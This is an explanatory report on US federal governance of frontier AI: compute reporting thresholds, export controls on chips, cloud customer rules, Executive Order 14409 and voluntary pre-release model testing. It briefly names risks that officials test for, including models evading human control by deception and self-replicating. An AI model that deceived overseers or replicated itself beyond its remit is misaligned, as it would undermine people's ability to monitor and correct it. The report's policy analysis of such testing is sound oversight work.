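# US federal policy instruments for frontier AI: reporting, compute governance and deregulation

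## Frontier AI and the tools the federal government has

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest capability of its time. Since 2022, the US federal government has tried to influence who can build such models, who can obtain them and when companies release them. It has used reporting requirements, pre-release testing, orders to individual companies, export controls on computer chips, research funding and, under the second Trump administration, the removal of earlier rules. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring developers to report on, test or obtain a license for frontier models. Officials have therefore relied mostly on powers Congress granted for other purposes, such as supplying the military and controlling exports.

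No fixed level of ability makes a model a frontier model. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, calls the term "a moving relative benchmark". It names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear US leaders and says Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also developing models of this class.

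"Frontier" is a moving benchmark that officials cannot enforce, so each executive order has set its own test for which models it covers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter, used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses the term "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security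 Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of cyber capability. Developers could apply Biden's definition to their own models, but under Trump's order they have to ask whether a model is covered.

Since the end of September 2026, federal documents have often used "super intelligence" or "SI" for the same technology, because Trump signed an order replacing the older term. The White House announced the order in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

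### Chips, weights and releases

A trained model consists of model weights, the learned numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. During training, computers run the model on enormous amounts of text and other data, measure the error in its predictions, adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeat. Engineers count the total arithmetic, called training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as an addition or a multiplication.

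Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip that analysts now use as a unit of measure, performs at most about 10^15 floating-point operations a second at the precision common in training. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2023, would take one H100 more than 300 years. Ten thousand H100s working in parallel would take twelve days at full speed, but much longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Developers keep the chips close together in large data centers to reduce that waiting.

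In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025), Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the training time of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 90 to 100 days. By December 2025, a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size every month. A legal threshold set at a fixed number of operations will therefore cover more models over time unless someone updates it.

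*How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to faster hardware. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, and an H100 cost $34,000 at release. At that price, 100,000 H100s cost $3.4 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. About half of that capacity in 2025 went to serving customers, so a chip shortage limits how widely a company can offer a model as well as how large a model it can train.

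*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why chips are an attractive target for government action. Outsiders can detect large clusters by their power use and the size of their buildings. Because chips are physical objects, sellers can withhold them from a buyer. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, a few companies control the key steps of production. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, three firms make most of the fast memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. US export rules measure a chip by its Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 doing about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of about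 16,000.

Sastry and colleagues also list weaknesses of compute governance. Better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware, some narrow models are dangerous but need little compute, and controls give buyers a reason to smuggle hardware or build their own supply. Renting also makes compute harder to govern. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and a foreign company can rent time on chips that never enter its country.

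Weights are much harder to control because they are a computer file. Anyone who has the file can run the model, using far fewer chips than training required, or retrain it to remove its safeguards. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Proliferation is the spread of a model or its abilities to people whom neither the developer nor the government chose, whether by publication, theft, copying or export. It can happen without the file through distillation, in which a developer with only ordinary access to one model trains another on its outputs to reproduce some of its abilities. A government can respond by requiring better security, restricting the export of weights, or pursuing those who copy. Much of its interest comes from foreign-government threats, which include theft, attack or military use of AI by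 a hostile country.

The third place to act is the release, when a company opens a model to the public or to selected customers. Most leading US developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, so they can delay a release, limit it to a few partners or shut off access later. Officials can test the model before it is released. The drawback is that this comes late, because employees can use the finished model and spies can steal it before its release.

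### Legal forms, from strongest to weakest

| Legal form | Who makes it | Whom it binds | What backs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote of both houses over a veto | Everyone it covers, agencies included | Fines, prison or court orders, as Congress chose |
| Agency rule | An agency to which a statute gives the power | Every person or company in the class described | The penalties in that statute |
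| Executive order resting on a statute | The president | Officials at once; companies once an agency acts under the statute | Dismissal for officials; the statute's penalties for companies |
| License condition | The agency that grants the license | The license holder | Loss of the license, plus the penalties for breaking the underlying rule |
| Contract term | A federal agency and its supplier | Those two parties | Termination, damages, exclusion from later contracts |
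| Voluntary agreement | Any official and any company | Nobody, in law | Publicity, and the wish to stay on good terms with the government |

The ranking is by breadth and permanence, not severity, which depends on the statute behind each measure. Two statutes have mattered most for frontier AI. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct industry, and collect information from it, for national defense. A company officer who willfully refuses a demand for information risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require an export license, which is government permission to send a controlled item to a foreign country or person, or to give them access to controlled technology. Willful violations carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Only the export-control penalties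 are much of a deterrent to companies that spend billions of dollars a year on chips.

A federal statute, or a rule made under one, can also override the law of a state such as California (called preemption), but an executive order alone cannot.

Agencies usually have to publish a draft rule and consider public comments before it takes effect. Congress exempted export controls from that requirement and from the usual way companies challenge rules in court, so officials can act very quickly. For example, a rule on remote access to chips took effect the day it was published, November 19, 2026, with public comments accepted until January 19, 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

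Executive orders get more attention than their legal force warrants. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* entry describes them as directives that the president writes to officials within the executive branch. To bind a company, the president needs a power from Congress or the Constitution. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order seizing the country's steel mills because he had no such power. Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act for its reporting requirement. Trump's June 2026 order invokes no comparable power over developers, disclaims any mandatory licensing of models, and creates no right enforceable in court. A president can also easily cancel an earlier order, as Trump did with Biden's on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

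License conditions apply to fewer people but can have more force. An agency may attach terms to a permission, such as a ban on the buyer reselling the chips, and breaching those terms violates export law. The Commerce Department can also inform a single company by letter that a particular product now needs a license, without publishing a rule. A contract term binds only a company that has chosen to sell to the government, but a dispute over terms can have consequences beyond the contract. The Defense Department has tried since early 2026 to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the two sides are fighting over it in federal court.

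Companies face no legal penalty for breaking a voluntary agreement, although lying to a federal agency is a crime even when the dealings are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI and with Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor and form a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Earlier agreements gave a Commerce Department institute access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. They did not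 cover other frontier developers or provide for publishing test results (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

How voluntary such an arrangement is depends on what else the government can do to the company. Critics call a system "de facto licensing" when companies need government approval in practice to release a model, though no law requires it. The Center for American Progress makes this charge, noting that OpenAI limited a release at the government's request two weeks after the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The timing suggests a connection but does not establish that OpenAI would otherwise have refused.

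### The main agencies

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls and decides on export licenses.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, is the federal body for testing AI models, and until 2025 its name was the US AI Safety Institute.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and code-breaking agency, decides which models count as covered frontier models.
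- The Treasury, best known in this field for financial sanctions, leads a new clearinghouse for software flaws and, according to Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), wrote and directed the November chip rule together with the National Security Council.
- The Defense Department, which also uses the name Department of War, buys AI for military use and sets the terms on which it buys.
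- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, directs the defense of civilian federal networks.
- Several White House offices, chiefly the National Security Council, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, coordinate the agencies and help to draft orders.

### Timeline

Morrison Foerster gives the dates of the chip rules. The dates of Trump's AI plan and orders are in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) and on the government website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*.

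- October 2022: BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI safety and security.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule on worldwide chip licensing.
- January 20, 2025: Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- July 2025: Trump releases the AI Action Plan.
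- December 11, 2025: Trump signs an executive order on state AI laws.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on frontier models and cybersecurity.
- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.
- September 29, 2026: Trump and AI company leaders sign the voluntary accord.
- November 19, 2026: BIS's remote-access rule takes effect and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.
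- December 2026: Public comment on the remote-access rule continues.

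## Mandatory reporting of large training runs and computing clusters, 2023 to 2025

In January 2024 the Commerce Department began requiring the largest US AI developers to tell it about models they were training or planned to train. The requirement came from section 4.2 of the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), better known as Executive Order 14110. It let officials demand information but gave them no power to stop a training run or hold back a release.

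### Who had to report, and what

Biden's order covered any company developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or "demonstrating an intent to develop" one. It also covered any company, individual or organization that acquired, built or held a large computing cluster. Cluster owners had to report where each cluster was and how much computing power it had. Developers had to report, "on an ongoing basis":

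- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and who held the model weights, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's standards agency, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on four abilities: making biological weapons easier to obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A developer that had not tested its model for self-replication, for example, had no results to disclose about it.

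The order defined a dual-use foundation model by its dangerous abilities, which nobody can measure before the model exists. Biden therefore told Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Until Commerce did so, the order's interim thresholds applied. BIS, which ran the reporting for Commerce, proposed its own conditions in September 2024.

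| What triggers a report | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | Maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second, links above 100 gigabits per second, all in one data center | More than 10^20 operations per second, links above 300 gigabits per second, no single-site condition |

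Biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences and are much smaller than general chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed them. BIS's cluster test required faster links than Biden's but, unlike Biden's, would have counted machines spread over several buildings as one cluster if the links between them were fast enough.

### Working out whether a run crosses the line

For a standard language model, engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

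training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 in the rule of thumb is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations. BIS's proposal told companies to count a combined multiply-and-add as two operations, as the rule of thumb does; counting it as one would have halved a company's total.

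Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. If the model is "dense", meaning that every parameter works on every token, the estimate is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations,

or a little over a third of the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024 with open weights, was almost exactly this size, and by Meta's own figure it took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A developer would have to train the 400-billion-parameter model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

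Many newer models are a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or one-thirtieth of the threshold.

The biological threshold of 10^23 operations is much easier to cross. A thousand H100s could reach it in about three days. In February 2025, the Arc Institute released Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model with open weights. Training it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, more than 20 times the threshold.

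The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at the usual 16-bit precision. Neither the order nor the proposal specified a precision, and an H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits, so 50,000 might have been enough to meet the threshold. Real training runs get perhaps 40% of the theoretical speed. A cluster at the threshold would then do 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second and reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster a quarter of that size would need about 116 days. A developer could therefore cross the model threshold without owning a reportable cluster, which is a good reason to have both tests.

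### What the government collected

BIS sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants*, from the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, described the aim at the time as giving officials advance notice of the next ChatGPT. Commerce released almost no details. Six months later, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) found little information about the requirements beyond the order and officials' public remarks.

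In October 2024, the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) gave the first account of the results. By then, developers had reported red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and clusters capable of such training. The announcement named no company and gave no findings. The Defense Production Act keeps such information confidential unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. Outsiders therefore know that the government obtained reports, but not whether the reports changed any decision.

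A survey describes an industry at one moment, and the order called for continuous reporting. BIS set out a permanent system in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. It would have worked as follows:

1. Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it had done a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to within six months.
2. BIS would send questions about training, weight security, red-team results and other risks to national security. The company would have 30 days to answer.
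3. BIS could return an incomplete answer for correction within 14 days, and ask follow-up questions with a seven-day deadline.
4. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that every quarter, and could stop after seven such confirmations in a row.

The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. It would have treated universities and nonprofit laboratories as companies. It would not have covered a Chinese developer training models in China.

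BIS expected the reporting burden to be small. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. If there were 15, that is about 330 hours each, which is very little for companies that buy tens of thousands of chips. BIS also acknowledged that the 10^26 threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", so at the start companies would mostly have reported plans.

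Comments closed on October 11, 2024. BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, so the survey was the only part of the reporting system that operated.

### Foreign customers of US cloud companies

Foreign developers can rent US chips, and section 4.2 addressed this through the companies that rent them out. According to the Federal Register's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), Commerce's proposal of January 29, 2024 combined two presidential instructions. The day before he left office in January 2021, Trump ordered rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Biden's 2023 order added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained large models.

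The proposed text, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces, resembles the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. Before opening an account, a provider would have to find out whether the customer was foreign. It would collect a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, along with the identity of anyone owning at least 25% of the business. The provider would keep these records for two years after the account was closed or last used. It would also have to make foreign resellers of its services do the same, and cut off those that refused.

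If a provider learned that a foreign customer's deal could lead to the training of a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks, it would have 15 days to report. The report would cover the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protected its weights. Commerce gave the example of a US company that invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits. The investor would have to report the deal if it had reason to believe that the credits would be used to train such a model.

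Commerce left the exact size of a reportable model to later guidance. Biden's interim test covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer could therefore have avoided the test by training for longer on a smaller cluster.

This proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Willful violations of the act carry the same maximum criminal penalties as breaches of export controls. Commerce could also have barred particular foreign customers, or accounts from particular countries, after finding that they used US cloud services for cyberattacks.

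Comments closed on April 29, 2024, and AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. Trump has kept the rule's older legal basis, the 2021 order, in effect. His March 2026 notice continuing the cyber emergency lists that order among the measures taken under it (Federal Register, 2026). BIS addressed foreign use of rented chips again in November 2026 with its remote-access rule, this time under export control law.

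### Compute as a stand-in for danger

A big advantage of training compute as a reporting trigger is that developers know roughly how much they will use months in advance, because they have to reserve the chips. More compute has also generally produced more capable models, but it is only loosely linked to danger. Critics objected to the thresholds during BIS's comment period, including the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank (Omaar, 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*).

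I think the most serious problem is efficiency.

 

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that rate held, a result that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was trained with less than that, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on the tests DeepSeek published. A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of models that are as capable as those it was meant to cover.

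Developers have also moved compute to later stages. After initial training they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and software rewards correct answers. They also let the finished model reason at length before it replies. BIS defined training to include reinforcement learning but did not say whether a company should add the compute from each stage together. California's 2025 frontier AI law uses the same 10^26 figure and does add the stages. Neither rule counts the compute a model uses while answering. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, its less capable predecessor.

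Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 reasoning model, to retrain several smaller open-weight models. The retrained version of a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests. Alibaba had trained the original on up to 18 trillion tokens, using about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, and the retraining added very little. The total is under 4% of the reporting threshold and excludes the compute used to train R1, which the formula does not count.

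Some models exceeded the 10^26 threshold, but only after the reporting requirement was revoked. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 used several times that much training compute and that GPT-4.5 probably exceeded the threshold. Both came out in February 2025, within six weeks of the revocation. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 at roughly 5 × 10^26. The evidence for 2026 is mostly about hardware because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training compute of their leading models. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 Microsoft's Atlanta site could reach 10^26 in about a week. Judging from hardware capacity, most flagship models of 2026 have probably exceeded the threshold.

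Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute should serve as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of the models themselves should determine what happens next. The filter costs little to apply, doesn't require developers to reveal technical secrets, and exempts almost all of them. A company that has to report unnecessarily loses some staff time. Biden's order also required the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly.

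This argument supports using 10^26 operations as the threshold for reporting, but it is weak support for using that threshold to decide which models are safe. It also does little to address the models the threshold misses. Lowering it to 3 × 10^24 would have covered a model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 if a US company had built it, but also many models that pose no unusual risk. The classified capability test in Trump's 2026 order assesses danger more directly, but it requires a model to test, so it cannot give notice of a training run before it starts.

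### Whether the Defense Production Act allows it

The legal dispute concerned section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". According to Lawfare, Biden relied on this authority, which is in Title VII, and not on Title I. The Title I power is better known and stronger, because it lets the government compel companies to put its orders first.

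Supporters start from the breadth of section 705, which covers whatever information the president considers "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act and expressly includes studies of whether US industry can support national defense. Bullock and colleagues, of the Institute for Law & AI, reject the objection that AI is not a national emergency, because section 705 does not require one. They also argue that a law about production can cover safety, because safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product and BIS has asked about security before. Its 2018 study of the C-17 military aircraft's supply chain included more than ten pages on physical and cyber security spending.

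BIS explained the connection to defense in its 2024 proposal. It said military suppliers were starting to build AI into aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software. To rely on such models, the government needed to know who was making them, whether they worked reliably, and whether an enemy could disable or steal them. BIS also said it had to prepare the defense industry for adversaries using the models, a reason further from the usual purpose of an industrial survey.

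The best case against the requirement is *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Mehra accepts that section 705 is a plausible source of authority for the disclosure rules. But the section lets the president collect information to carry out the act, whose purpose is to ensure that the country has the goods it needs for defense. Presidents have used the act for weapons, minerals, an oil pipeline, ventilators and vaccines. On this view, a demand for safety data that leads to no production, stockpiling or purchase is disguised regulation.

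Mehra's reading of the order is less convincing than this reading of the statute. Mehra quotes passages from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle to show that Biden had broader social aims, such as preventing discrimination and labeling AI-generated content, but Section 4.2 itself refers to national defense and critical infrastructure.

The reporting requirement's lack of an end date was a bigger legal weakness. Although Bullock and colleagues lean toward the government's side, they call the open-ended requirement unusual because earlier surveys were one-time. They also note that President George H. W. Bush objected in 1992 to using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime, though his statement is not legally binding. The January 2024 survey was therefore on firmer legal ground than the quarterly system would have been.

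Opponents in court could also have invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before the executive branch decides matters of great economic or political importance. An article from NDU Press (2025), the National Defense University's publisher, describes a scenario in which defense contractors use the doctrine to block wartime production orders under the act. The doctrine would be harder to use against a reporting requirement that required a few hundred hours of work from each of 15 companies, unless judges saw the reports as the first step toward regulating the whole industry.

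The Washington Times (2024) reported in March 2024 that the House oversight committee was divided over whether the order was an illegal abuse of power. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a group that campaigns for limited government, asked BIS to withdraw the proposed rule, calling it a misuse of the act and a threat to trade secrets. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on whether it was legal.

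## Voluntary government review of models before release

Under Biden's reporting requirement, officials could learn that a powerful model was coming, but they needed the developer's consent to try it, and they still do. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to agree, in August 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute (now CAISI) would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. It planned to study their abilities and risks and, with its British counterpart, suggest safety improvements.

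Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. CAISI also renegotiated the two older ones to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testers can't find out whether a model is able to write attack code if it refuses to try. Staff from other agencies can join the tests, which may take place in classified facilities.

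The public learns very little from these reviews. In its announcement, NIST did not name the models tested in the 40 evaluations or give any findings. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

### Mythos and the draft that Trump pulled

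The new order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software flaws far faster than earlier ones. Anthropic feared that hackers would use it against critical infrastructure, so it kept the model from the public and shared it with the government and a small group of US technology and financial companies. The White House then reportedly stopped Anthropic from adding more companies to that group (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but officials did not apply the same scrutiny to its release.

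Officials disagreed about what should replace this improvised control of one model. In late April the White House cyber office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, and the White House chief of staff publicly rebuked him. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep leading the tests, while the intelligence agencies wanted to lead them instead. Kahn notes that CAISI's staff did not necessarily have the security agencies' classified information or advanced hacking expertise.

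The draft that came out of these talks let developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they supported it. On May 21, Trump postponed the signing when technology executives were already traveling to Washington for the ceremony. He said "I didn't like certain aspects of it" and that it could cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

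David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had lobbied against the draft. He reportedly argued that voluntary review would work as a licensing system in practice, slow down releases, and be easy for a later administration to make mandatory. The Washington Post reported that calls from Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also helped persuade Trump. Musk and Meta denied this and said the conversations took place after Trump had decided, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Technology companies had also pushed to cut the 90 days to 14.

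Trump signed Executive Order 14409 twelve days later. The only substantial change after May 21 was that the period was cut from 90 days to 30. The May draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints in full, was already voluntary and had the same clause ruling out licensing, word for word. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing the shorter period and keeping the system voluntary, and says he also pushed for the licensing clause. The opponents may have won those last two points earlier in the negotiations.

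Choosing 30 days over three months was arguably an improvement. A company that volunteers for review gives up sales while its competitors keep releasing models, so a three-month wait would have been a strong reason not to take part. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also favors 30 days for a voluntary system.

### How the order works

The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets out the review in section 3:

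1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and to choose the score at which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
2. When a developer asks whether a model it is still building meets that standard, the NSA director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
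3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property apply.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

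The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. The order doesn't specify how long the partners' early access should last or what happens if the testers find something alarming, and it gives the testers no power to delay a release.

The clause disclaiming mandatory licensing, at the end of section 3, limits only what officials can do under that section. A later section preserves every power agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic.

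The order also told the Treasury to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. If several companies use powerful models to scan the same widely used program, they will find many of the same flaws, and the people who maintain the program can't fix everything at once. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, confirm that the reported flaws are real, and decide which ones to fix first. This part of the order is aimed most directly at the Mythos problem, because it helps defenders whether or not a developer submits its model for review.

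The White House launched the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name GOLD EAGLE. It depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That law was due to expire on September 30, 2026. A senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). In August the Senate voted to extend the law, but only until December 11. Funding was also uncertain because the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

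### A finished framework that nobody may read

Reviews began before there were written rules for them. The government worked with OpenAI ahead of the July 9 release of GPT-5.6, and Google said on July 21 that it had given officials early access to a cybersecurity model (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

The White House said it had completed the framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 officials went through the framework with those companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but did not plan to publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but does not require the framework to be kept secret. Asked about this, a White House official said being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes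 AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

The known details come from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. Open-weight models are exempt. The classified benchmark may make the definition more precise, at least for cyber capability. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have only limited access. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and they asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

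Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against what it sees as abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few categories of documents. On October 30 the government said it had found 30 such records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index that came with the refusal.

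| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31, 2026 | National security; the 2015 cyber information law; privileged internal communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | May 24, 2026 | Privileged internal communications |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

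The index shows that officials were clearing trusted partners by June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework. They justified withholding the messages by saying the partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This suggests that developers propose customers and the government approves or rejects them, which gives officials a say in who can buy a new model first. The only record the government cited for its legal authority was an unsigned draft of an executive order.

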